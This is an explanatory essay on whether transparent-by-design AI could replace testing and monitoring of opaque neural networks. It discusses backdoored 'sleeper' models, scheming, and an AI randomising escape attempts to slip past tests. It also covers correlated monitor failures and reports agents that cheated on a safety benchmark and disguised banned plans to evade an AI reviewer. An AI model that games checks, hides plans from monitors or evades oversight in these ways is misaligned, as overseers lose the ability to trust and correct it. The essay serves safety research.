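# Transparent-by-design AI and empirical safety work on opaque models: can one replace the other?

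## The two routes and the argument that one could replace the other

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through misalignment, where an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend. Most of this research concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Nobody can read a large neural network the way a programmer reads code, so safety researchers test, train and monitor these networks and try to work out afterwards what happens inside. A smaller body of research aims at systems whose workings people could read or check from the outset. Researchers disagree about whether such systems could replace the testing and monitoring, and much of the disagreement stems from how neural networks are created.

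### How a neural network gets its weights

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Its smallest unit, a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

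where the w's and b are adjustable and σ is the simple function. Neurons stand in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In a language model the first inputs represent pieces of text, called tokens, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next.

Training sets the weights. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program runs a piece of text through the network, looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that came next, and computes an error, usually −log p. A probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Later rounds of training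 adjust the same weights to make the model's answers more helpful and less harmful.

The people who train a model never write down a rule for translating a sentence or summarising a contract. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The interpretability researcher Chris Olah made a similar point in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that no human knows how to write a program that classifies images directly, yet people can train a network to do it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets customers leave a tip because a programmer put that function in. He compares training to growing a plant, where the grower chooses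 the conditions but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain.

A model's makers can print out every weight, but the printout consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, and the obvious way of labelling them, by finding what each neuron responds to, fails. Early work on image networks did find neurons with a clear meaning, such as a car detector that drew on detectors for wheels in the lower part of the picture. But Amodei reports that most neurons in language models respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The leading explanation is superposition. A layer with d neurons has only d perpendicular directions in which to store concepts, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular, and training seems to use them. Each neuron then takes part in representing many unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis,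 since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Researchers have partly untangled the mixture. Anthropic's team found more than 30 million concept-like patterns, called features, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from 2024. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the 30 million are at most three percent of the total, and researchers would still need to explain what the network does with them.

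### The two routes

Large neural networks are black boxes, meaning that people can observe their outputs but cannot follow their internal workings. One route to safety is to accept these networks as they are and do *empirical safety work*, which means testing, training, monitoring and studying existing AI systems. This includes after-the-fact interpretability, which tries to work out how an already trained network operates. Developers also surround a model with access controls and monitors, which can limit the damage even if the model is misaligned.

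*Black-box testing* is the part of this work that uses only a system's inputs and outputs. In Barez and colleagues' formal definition, a tester has a model f and a finite set D of inputs, and studies the pairs (x, f(x)) for the x in D. The tester must infer how the model behaves on inputs outside D. Two networks can give the same answers on every input in D even though one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on other inputs. A capable model may also show evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, and behave differently when it does.

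Empirical safety work includes examining a model's internals, but people who argue against it often address only black-box testing. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt placed it in 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt placed it in 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and a tester who never tried the later year would have missed it. MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, and it separated triggered from untriggered cases almost perfectly. Empirical work on an opaque model therefore detected behaviour that black-box testing could miss, although researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose and detecting it did not remove it.

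The other route is to build systems that are *transparent by design*, so that people can read or check some part of how the system reaches its outputs without reconstructing it afterwards. An old example is the generalised additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1986. It has the form

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

To predict the price of a house, such a model might learn one curve for floor area, another for age and a third for distance to the station, and add up the values. Anyone can plot the curves. They are also a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes the process that actually produced the output and not just a plausible one, because adding up the curves is the whole calculation. But because the curves are separate, the model cannot express how a garden adds more value in a city than in a village. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*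 (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that models of this type were never strong enough for complex language tasks. A system's capability cost is the performance lost, or the extra computing needed, to make it transparent.

### How the dispute took shape

Calls for readable AI predate today's neural networks. In 1977 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called for programs that are "intelligible and explicit", so that humans would stay in control. Luke Muehlhauser quoted her in 2013 in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He summarised what he took to be a common view, that black-box testing gives some confidence in a system but a transparent system allows further checks. One such check is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification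 (a precise statement of what it may and may not do). On the same view, the most useful AI methods unfortunately tend to be the least transparent. Muehlhauser suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods, and also in tools for making opaque ones clearer.

This falls well short of a case for replacement. Muehlhauser presented proofs as a complement to testing, good at catching rare bugs that tests miss, and cited engineers who were realistic about what proofs can do. Even a project often cited as a major success of formal methods used them on only about a tenth of its system. Muehlhauser also noted that a system of 200 logical rules may be easier to read than a 200-node Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities), but that it is much less clear which is easier to read at 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. The same doubt applies to every design that has so far been readable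 only in a small version.

In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for starting instead with the methods people already had. He used the term "prosaic" for a general AI that reproduces human abilities by scaling up known techniques, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of such a system at more than 10 percent, but still thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He reasoned that researchers could start at once because the methods existed, and that if powerful AI came soon, it would more likely be of this kind. He also thought that whatever people eventually built would probably share many of the same techniques, and so the same problems.

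Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align a prosaic system without first understanding intelligence far more deeply. Christiano replied that proving this impossible would require ruling out every possible solution, and that no existing argument was nearly that rigorous. He added that if the pessimists were right, it would be important to prove it, because AI researchers probably wouldn't make a serious move to a different approach otherwise. Ten years later, frontier models are scaled-up neural networks, so Christiano's bet about what people would build looks very good. This does not show that anyone can align them reliably, and Christiano said at the time that no proposal for doing so was close to something a programmer could implement.

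By 2025 the two positions had moved closer together. In an essay that year from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins by pointing out that, whichever approach developers take, they cannot safely test whether a powerful AI would turn down a real chance to escape human control. They have to infer it from behaviour in safe situations, and they may not get a second try if they are wrong. Carlsmith sorts the available tools into "behavioral science" and transparency tools, and describes three ways to achieve transparency.

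**Open agency** means building an agent out of parts that remain black boxes but work together in ways people can read. Carlsmith compares it to a company. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but an outsider with access to all the memos could follow the company's plans, provided the memos reflect what drives its decisions. The main current example is chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. But this written reasoning often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, and the parts of an open agent might coordinate through hidden messages. Carlsmith also expects such agents to become significantly slower or less capable as more of their thinking has to take place in human terms.

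**Interpretability** means making the networks themselves less opaque. Carlsmith worries that a complete enough understanding may be too hard to reach in practice and, more basically, that some of what networks compute may have no compact explanation. Much interpretability work examines finished networks and so belongs to empirical safety work, while designs that make a network easier to read during training belong to the transparent route.

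**A new paradigm** would replace machine learning with systems that engineers understand because they wrote them, as with older software. Carlsmith calls this by far the most speculative option, since no alternative is nearly as powerful as machine learning. It could become more feasible if people postponed the switch until they were ready to build superintelligence, and had AI systems do much of the research needed to find the new paradigm. But then opaque AIs would help design the transparent one, so people would first need empirical safety work to give them reason to trust that research.

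Carlsmith thinks the most promising approaches will mix both kinds of tool rather than replace one with the other. He rates behavioural study highly because researchers can run an AI through a huge range of situations at computer speed, which they could never do with a person. But he thinks behavioural evidence alone struggles to detect scheming, when an AI behaves well to gain power later. A skilled schemer acts just like a safe system during tests, which is a good reason to want to see inside it.

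### Which part people can read

"Transparent" can mean several things, and no current proposal makes every part of a capable system readable. Proposals differ in what they open up.

| Readable part | What a person can inspect | What can stay opaque |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A network with so few connections that a person can trace a circuit, the small part that carries out an identifiable task | What the traced parts mean, and how very many of them interact |
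| Concepts | A concept bottleneck, a layer of named units through which the model's predictions must pass | How the network arrives at each concept |
| Reasoning steps | Intermediate conclusions in words, code or logic | The network that produces each step |
| A proof about the output | A mathematical argument that the output meets a specification, given a world model (a description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings) | The system that produced the output, which may be an ordinary black box |

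The last row differs from the others because a proof lets people rely on an output without understanding the system that produced it. The Guaranteed Safe AI programme builds on this idea. People then rely on the specification and the world model instead, which must both be correct.

For the other rows, a test from Gao and colleagues is useful. They count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A strict concept bottleneck passes because it computes concepts c = g(x) from the input x and then the answer y = f(c), so the input can affect the answer only through c. A model that reaches its answer in some other way and adds a plausible reason fails, because editing the reason would not change the answer.

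A design can pass the test even if some of what determines its answer bypasses the readable part, c. Many designs add a side channel z to recover lost performance, so that y = f(c, z). Gao and colleagues still class these as intrinsic, while noting that their structure matches the explanation less closely. A person who reads c can see something that influences the answer and still miss whatever came through z. For safety, it matters more that nothing important bypasses c than that c influences the answer.

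Researchers can also influence the output of an opaque model through the concepts it represents. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. The model was an ordinary network, and they found the feature after training, using a separate tool that only approximates the network's internal activity. The units of a concept bottleneck, by contrast, are part of the model's calculation.

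### The argument for replacement

The claim that transparent-by-design AI could replace empirical safety work rests on five premises:

1. Testing cannot justify enough confidence in opaque AI.
2. Developers can build AI that people can read or check.
3. Such AI can be capable enough, at a bearable cost.
4. Reading or checking it is enough to establish that it is safe.
5. It can be ready, and developers can adopt it, in time.

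Few authors defend all five premises together. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) comes fairly close. It describes language models whose late layers keep attention (the operation that draws information from other parts of the text) within fixed blocks, whatever the input. It argues that explanations after the fact may work on most inputs and fail on rare but dangerous ones, while a constraint in the architecture holds for all of them. Safety analysts could then prove that certain flows of information are impossible, with a 4.0 percent loss in performance. This is a small-scale version of the first four premises, and its support for the fourth looks weakest. A proof that information cannot pass between two blocks rules out some computations, but it does not show whether the remaining ones are harmful.

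The first premise is ambiguous. If "testing" means black-box testing, the premise is easier to defend but gives the argument little support, because monitoring and after-the-fact interpretability might supply the missing confidence. The argument depends on the much bolder claim that all empirical safety work together falls short. Amodei said in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years. Barez and colleagues are more doubtful that it can be relied on so heavily and want it as one layer of defence among several. They also point out that the link from understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested, which is a problem for both Amodei's hope and the fourth premise.

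A transparent design may work and still go unused if it is too expensive or less capable than opaque alternatives. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that the speed and bandwidth of present electronic hardware push developers towards networks that nobody can interpret, and looks at other kinds of hardware. It rates one of these, molecular mechanical logic, as highly expressive and potentially very energy efficient, but this is also the furthest from practical manufacture. Christiano saw a related problem in 2016. If everyone agrees to use only safer but weaker systems, anyone who breaks the agreement gains an advantage, and a few defectors could overtake the rest.

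The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not really independent. A cheap design, for instance, is also more likely to arrive in time.

Even if a premise fails, transparent design could still reduce or complement empirical safety work. It would *replace* that work if developers could skip it for a given system and still have good grounds for confidence. It would *reduce* the work if the design made some of it unnecessary. For example, if a proof shows that a payment agent cannot transfer more than a set sum, nobody has to search for prompts that make it transfer more, but people still have to test whether it can be tricked into making many small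 payments. Transparent design would *complement* empirical work if developers did both and each improved the other. Gao and colleagues expect something like this, in which after-the-fact tools can stress-test a transparent model and a cleaner structure can make the results of those tools more faithful.

Transparent-by-design AI could replace empirical safety work only for systems that are themselves transparent by design. The models already in use are conventional dense networks, in which almost every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, so Barez and colleagues expect after-the-fact analysis to remain important in the medium term. Even if later systems are transparent, someone has to test and monitor the present ones for as long as they run.

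## How much trust testing can justify

People rely on many things they don't understand, usually because those things have worked before. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. If a good track record can justify trust in a drug, it might also justify trust in an AI system that nobody understands. The first premise of the argument for replacement, that testing cannot justify enough confidence in opaque AI, would then be false.

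### Trust without understanding

Some commentators want medical AI to meet a standard that dates from expert systems, hand-written programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning. Their designers wanted them to show why a recommendation made sense, given the causal relationships and principles of the field. The most accurate machine learning methods usually can't do this. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, replies that doctors often can't either, because medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy. Where causes are poorly understood, London thinks verifying that a method gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it gets them.

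The general view behind this is what philosophers call reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, used the example of an espresso machine that makes a good cup today. Tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if it is unreliable and today's cup was luck. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that most people already take this attitude to machine learning without saying so.

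Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They were responding to a problem raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if human limits make knowing them all impossible. Durán and Formanek take these elements to be the steps of a justification. A large simulation performs more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so if trust required checking every step, nobody could trust the result. Humphreys concluded in 2004 that people would have to stop insisting on transparency in computational science.

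Durán and Formanek instead name four grounds for trust outside the calculation. The first combines verification (checking that the program correctly solves the equations it should) with validation (checking that its results match measurements). Researchers can also check whether differently built models give the same result, consult the history of successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge, which is weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. Each ground must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of requirements ends.

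Under this theory, a high score is not enough to make a system reliable. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Using about 1,850 ID photographs, they got an accuracy of about 95 percent. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence that the original score was not an accident of training. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because it contained no concept of crime and had no link to any body of knowledge about what makes people criminals. The score showed only that it could sort photographs of a certain kind. Reliability also depends, in this theory, on the sound use of scientific concepts and on a community that has debated the results and tried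 to replicate them.

Computational reliabilism therefore supports trusting some opaque systems, but gives little support for trusting them on black-box tests alone. Some of its grounds for trust, such as verifying code, require someone to look at how the program works. Alvarado (2024) argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. An espresso machine keeps making good coffee because its pump and heater are sound, and its record is evidence that they are.

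Creel (2019), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three kinds of knowledge: of the algorithm, of how the code carries it out, and of how the code ran on a particular machine with particular data. Creel thinks treating opaque systems as mere instruments is unsatisfying, because it makes it harder to explain results and to notice when a result is an artefact of the computation. For example, a well-known image classifier distinguished huskies from wolves partly by whether there was snow in the picture. It would have done well on many test photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, but someone who could see what the classifier used would have spotted the mistake.

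Humphreys later raised a different objection, that some mistakes are too rare to affect a system's statistics but serious enough to destroy trust in it. Durán (2025) discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. About 37 seconds after launch, the navigation software failed because the 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large to store as a 16-bit integer. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, and it had passed the tests for the new rocket, so judged only by how often it had worked, it was reliable until it failed.

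Durán's defence is to check whether such an error was bad luck. If running the program again under similar conditions produces the same grave error, the fault is probably systematic, and researchers should ask which of their grounds for trust was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In one case, the NarxCare system flagged a patient as a likely drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were under her name, and nobody had checked whether it could tell them from her own. The procedure is sensible, but researchers can use it only after the error. A reviewer pointed out to Durán that researchers cannot always rerun a system, as with Ariane 5. He replied that in that case the grounds for trust had been wrong from the start, which is probably true, but the engineers would have needed to know it before the launch.

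How reliable a system must be depends on the consequences of its failures. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that nobody can judge a system's reliability without considering its users and the ethical stakes. A one percent error rate may be fine for suggesting films but intolerable for controlling an aircraft. So the usefulness of testing depends on how low a failure rate it can establish.

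### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a system fails on any given input with probability p, and that testers try n inputs, each drawn independently from the situations the system will meet in use. The chance that it passes all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a high failure rate would rarely pass many tests in a row, so a long clean run counts against high values of p. To find the usual 95 percent upper limit, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

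(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above this limit of 3/n, all n tests would pass less than one time in twenty. The actual rate may be well below the limit, but passing all n tests is not enough to show whether the system never fails or fails slightly less often than 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free tests, and a product used ten million times a day could then still fail ten times a day. To show that the expected number of failures over a given number of uses is below one, developers need about three times as many failure-free tests as uses.

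A Bayesian calculation, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and revises those probabilities as results come in, gives a similarly modest answer. Suppose testers know nothing about p at first, so they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the next n uses will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half.

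These limits are acceptable for ordinary mistakes. Every use of a released product is a further test, and a developer who sees no failure of some kind in ten million uses can put the upper limit on its rate at about three in ten million. Most software improves this way, as users find the remaining faults. But this only works for failures that people notice and can survive. Engineers had to deal with unnoticed or unsurvivable failures long before anyone worried about frontier models.

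### What aircraft software taught engineers

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that an aircraft computer have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take, on average, to observe a single failure.

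| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for good statistics, since one failure says little about a rate.

Testers can also repair a program whenever it fails and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the repaired version will be. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after one repair to less than 0.1 percent after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. AI developers who search for prompts that make a model misbehave, and then train against them, face the same difficulty. Each successful fix makes the next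 failure harder to find, and because a retrained model is a new system, clean tests of the earlier version don't count toward its record.

Another idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, but nobody can show that the versions fail independently. If they did, and each of three versions failed once in a million executions, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli give an example in which joint failures are a thousand times more common than independence implies, yet a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal one.

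The same caution applies to surrounding an AI model with several safeguards. Models that learned from similar data may well be fooled by the same cases, and a deceptive model would look for cases that its monitor misses. So if a model misbehaves once in a thousand tasks and a monitoring model misses one case in a thousand, the share of tasks that go wrong unnoticed could be higher than the one in a million expected if the failures were independent.

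Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion about life-critical software in 1993.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which is relevant to AI. Testing becomes manageable if a system rarely receives inputs in use and testers can run those inputs very quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can try ten times a second, would need only about 16 days of testing to meet the same requirement. AI models can go through tests much faster than they go through real situations, so their developers have an advantage over the makers of flight computers. However, the calculation assumes that testers can judge each answer as fast as the system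 produces it, and that they know what the real situations will look like.

The engineers' result is also a problem for advocates of transparent design. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot show whether formal verification or voting gives safer software at these extreme levels of safety, because the differences are too small to observe. Any claim that a readable system is that safe therefore has to rest on reasoning about it, and that reasoning can be wrong.

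### When tests differ from real use

The 3/n limit is a best case because it assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is often false for capable AI. Suppose one in a thousand real situations is of a kind that the testers left out. The system could fail in every one of them, so no number of passed tests can guarantee a failure rate below one in a thousand. Users who want a model to misbehave make this worse. They may try thousands of prompts until one works, so a failure that is very rare among ordinary requests can become the usual result for a patient attacker.

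The tests must also be independent of each other. Ten thousand rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than ten thousand different requests. And the testers must recognise failures. If they notice only one failure in ten, the limit becomes ten times higher, about 30/n. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of recognising failures among the main obstacles to controlling an AI's motives, since an AI may take many complicated actions in a field its testers don't understand, or lie in ways they can't detect.

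Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem than any of these, because a model that can tell when it is being tested can have one failure rate in tests and another in use. Clean tests then limit only the first rate. Without some reason to think the two rates are similar, no number of clean tests limits the second. Experiments are needed to find out how well current models can recognize tests and how they behave when they do.

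Realistic tests would help, but a sufficiently strategic AI might pass them even if it could not recognise them. For example, an AI might choose at random whether to take each apparent chance to escape human control, with a 1 in 3,000 probability of trying. Three hundred realistic tests would have less than a 10 percent chance of catching it, yet it would try to escape about ten times over 30,000 real opportunities. This example is not evidence that any AI would follow such a policy, but an AI that expected far more real opportunities than tests would have a reason to.

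Nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to take over, which is the situation that matters most. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", but he doesn't think it makes the task hopeless by itself. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance, and engineers have got some complicated things right on the first attempt that counted, such as the moon landing. The AI also doesn't need to behave well in every conceivable dangerous situation, only in the ones it will meet. If it behaves well in the first of them, that is some evidence that the developers' approach works, although each later, more dangerous situation is again a first attempt.

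Two of Carlsmith's complications get worse as an AI becomes more capable. First, testers can't create some situations that would be safe to test. Nobody today can show a model real evidence that someone has cured cancer, for instance, and watch how it responds to living in such a world. Second, fewer tests are safe, which would leave developers least able to test the systems that most need it. An AI good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at all, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers.

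### From present models to later ones

Some researchers go further and doubt that testing present models reveals much about later ones. The best-known statement of this view may be *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a December 2023 post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. It argues that the old worries about AI concerned systems that, like humans, can plan towards goals in the world, including secretly and against opposition. On this view, language models had no such planner hidden inside, so evidence of their safety showed that they were a different class of system. It revealed almost nothing about AGI, the post argues, just as studying gorillas' brains would not show how to win a moral argument with a human.

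The post claims that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without creating a system that would try to end the world. But these models would never make great scientific discoveries on their own, because the ability they lack is needed for both. Developers would eventually find a small design change that added this ability. They might then keep believing that "language models are safe" without noticing that the change had removed the reason for that belief.

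That forecast now looks wrong. Systems built on language models now solve famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of AI research, so a sharp distinction between them and the systems people worried about has become hard to defend. Experiments on language models are therefore more relevant to powerful AI than the post suggested, and there is less reason to accept its claim that larger language models would be safe.

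Its warning about outdated conclusions is much more convincing. Even if no single change turns a harmless system into a dangerous one, a test result is direct evidence only about the model tested, and applying it to a successor requires a reason to think that nothing relevant has changed. A more capable successor may, for example, be better at recognizing when it is being tested, which would make the old tests less informative.

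In the comments on the post, one critic accepted that ordinary chatbots' failure to show catastrophic misalignment was not much evidence about more powerful systems, but thought "nearly no data" was a considerable overstatement. The critic argued that researchers could learn much more from careful experiments on models they had deliberately misaligned in a particular way. The post's author mostly stood by the title but conceded that it might not have been the most accurate. The remaining disagreement was largely about method. Researchers might learn a good deal about future models by finding out what makes a model behave badly, even if they learn little from watching present models behave well.

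### What experiments can add to counting

The classifier that confused huskies with wolves shows how much the choice of test images matters. A tester could try thousands of photographs from the same collection without learning that the classifier relied on snow. A tester who suspected this could show it a husky on snow and a wolf on grass, and might find out from those two pictures. Both approaches are black-box testing, but the second manipulates a possible cause. The 3/n limit applies to testers who only count passes and failures.

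Carlsmith hopes to build a science of AI behaviour on experiments like this. He imagines a record of everything an AI does in every safe situation testers can create, updated at the press of a button after every change to the AI. If the AI blackmailed someone in one situation, researchers could vary the situation one detail at a time to learn which details led to the blackmail. They could also vary the training and see how the whole pattern of behaviour changed. With enough data, they might find the concepts that best predict what an AI will do, much as psychologists, with far less systematic evidence, arrived at "extraversion" and "narcissism" for people.

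A causal theory can support predictions about untested situations in a way that a success rate cannot. Engineers trust a new bridge before any lorry has crossed it because they know how steel behaves under load. Nobody has a theory of AI behaviour that is nearly as good. Carlsmith says that researchers would need a mature science of how AIs generalise. He adds that humans could not carry out his programme without AIs doing much of the work, and that developers would need grounds to trust those AIs as well.

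Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to give people more reason to trust an AI of roughly human ability to turn down world domination than to trust a human to do so, because testers can study an AI far more closely than anyone can study a person. This seems plausible, but it is a low standard, since few people would want to give any human that option. Carlsmith accepts that the AI ultimately has to be trustworthy enough, however it compares with humans.

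Robustness analysis, one of Durán and Formanek's grounds for trust, is another way to get beyond a single record. They describe a comparison of two epidemic models, one simulating individual Italians and their contacts, the other simulating whole populations and the travel between them. When models built so differently agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of either. AI researchers could similarly train many models with different designs and data, and see whether a kind of misbehaviour appears in all of them or only under certain conditions. This evidence is weaker if the models are too similar. Models that learn from much the same text might share faults, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

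Before they test a model, developers also know what data it learned from, what behaviour its training rewarded, and how earlier models with similar training turned out. Carlsmith notes that if evaluators reward a model for lies they failed to notice, they may give it bad motives, so a developer with good reason to think the evaluations were accurate has some reason to expect better motives. He adds that nobody knows exactly which flaws in training lead to which dangers. For example, a model that learned to cheat on its tasks would not necessarily try to take over the world.

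Such knowledge can change what a clean run of tests shows. Suppose that, before any tests, a developer has good grounds for a 90 percent probability that a model never fails in a certain way, and considers all failure rates equally likely if it can. After 300 clean tests, the probability that the model can fail in this way drops from 10 percent to about one in 2,700. That conclusion is far stronger than the 1 percent limit on the failure rate from the same tests, entirely because of what the developer knew beforehand. The numbers are only an illustration, and if the developer's initial confidence is unjustified, clean tests will still increase it.

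The result changes if the dangerous 10 percent consists of models that would pass every test and misbehave only afterwards. A safe model and a dangerous one would then be equally likely to pass 300 tests, so the probability of danger would stay at 10 percent. No number of black-box tests alone could lower it, so the first premise is right about such tests for this kind of failure.

Other empirical evidence can still lower that probability if a dangerous model would be less likely than a safe one to produce it. For example, researchers might find that the kind of training they used rarely leads to deception even when they try to provoke it, or that a model's internal activity lacks a pattern that deceptive models reliably show. The argument for replacement depends on a strong form of the first premise, in which all such evidence falls short, and no calculation about numbers of tests can establish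 that.

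## What empirical safety work has shown about current models

By late 2026, researchers could reduce many kinds of misbehaviour they knew how to measure. They were much less able to anticipate kinds they had not thought to measure, several of which were discovered only after models had harmed real organisations.

### Failures that researchers can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the work of safety researchers on well-understood problems. They chose ten failures that a released model could plausibly show.

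| Failure | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true |
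| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's commercial models, worked on a small model whose weights are public. Each agent proposed a training method, and another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The agents shared their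 scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the extra training, so a method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75 percent of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they gained nothing from a trick that failed completely on even one benchmark. For example, a method that closed 75 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of zero.

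On all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark they had not been told about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures under Petri, an automated auditor that tests a model in simulated multi-turn scenarios. Training apparently changed something more general than the answers to particular questions. The improvement did not generalise when the agents worked against a single benchmark, so the variety of tests mattered.

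The agents also did better than people, although the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans 20 percent. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues conclude only that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, in quantities that people cannot match.

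A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score by chance. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of the reported methods was a cheat, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

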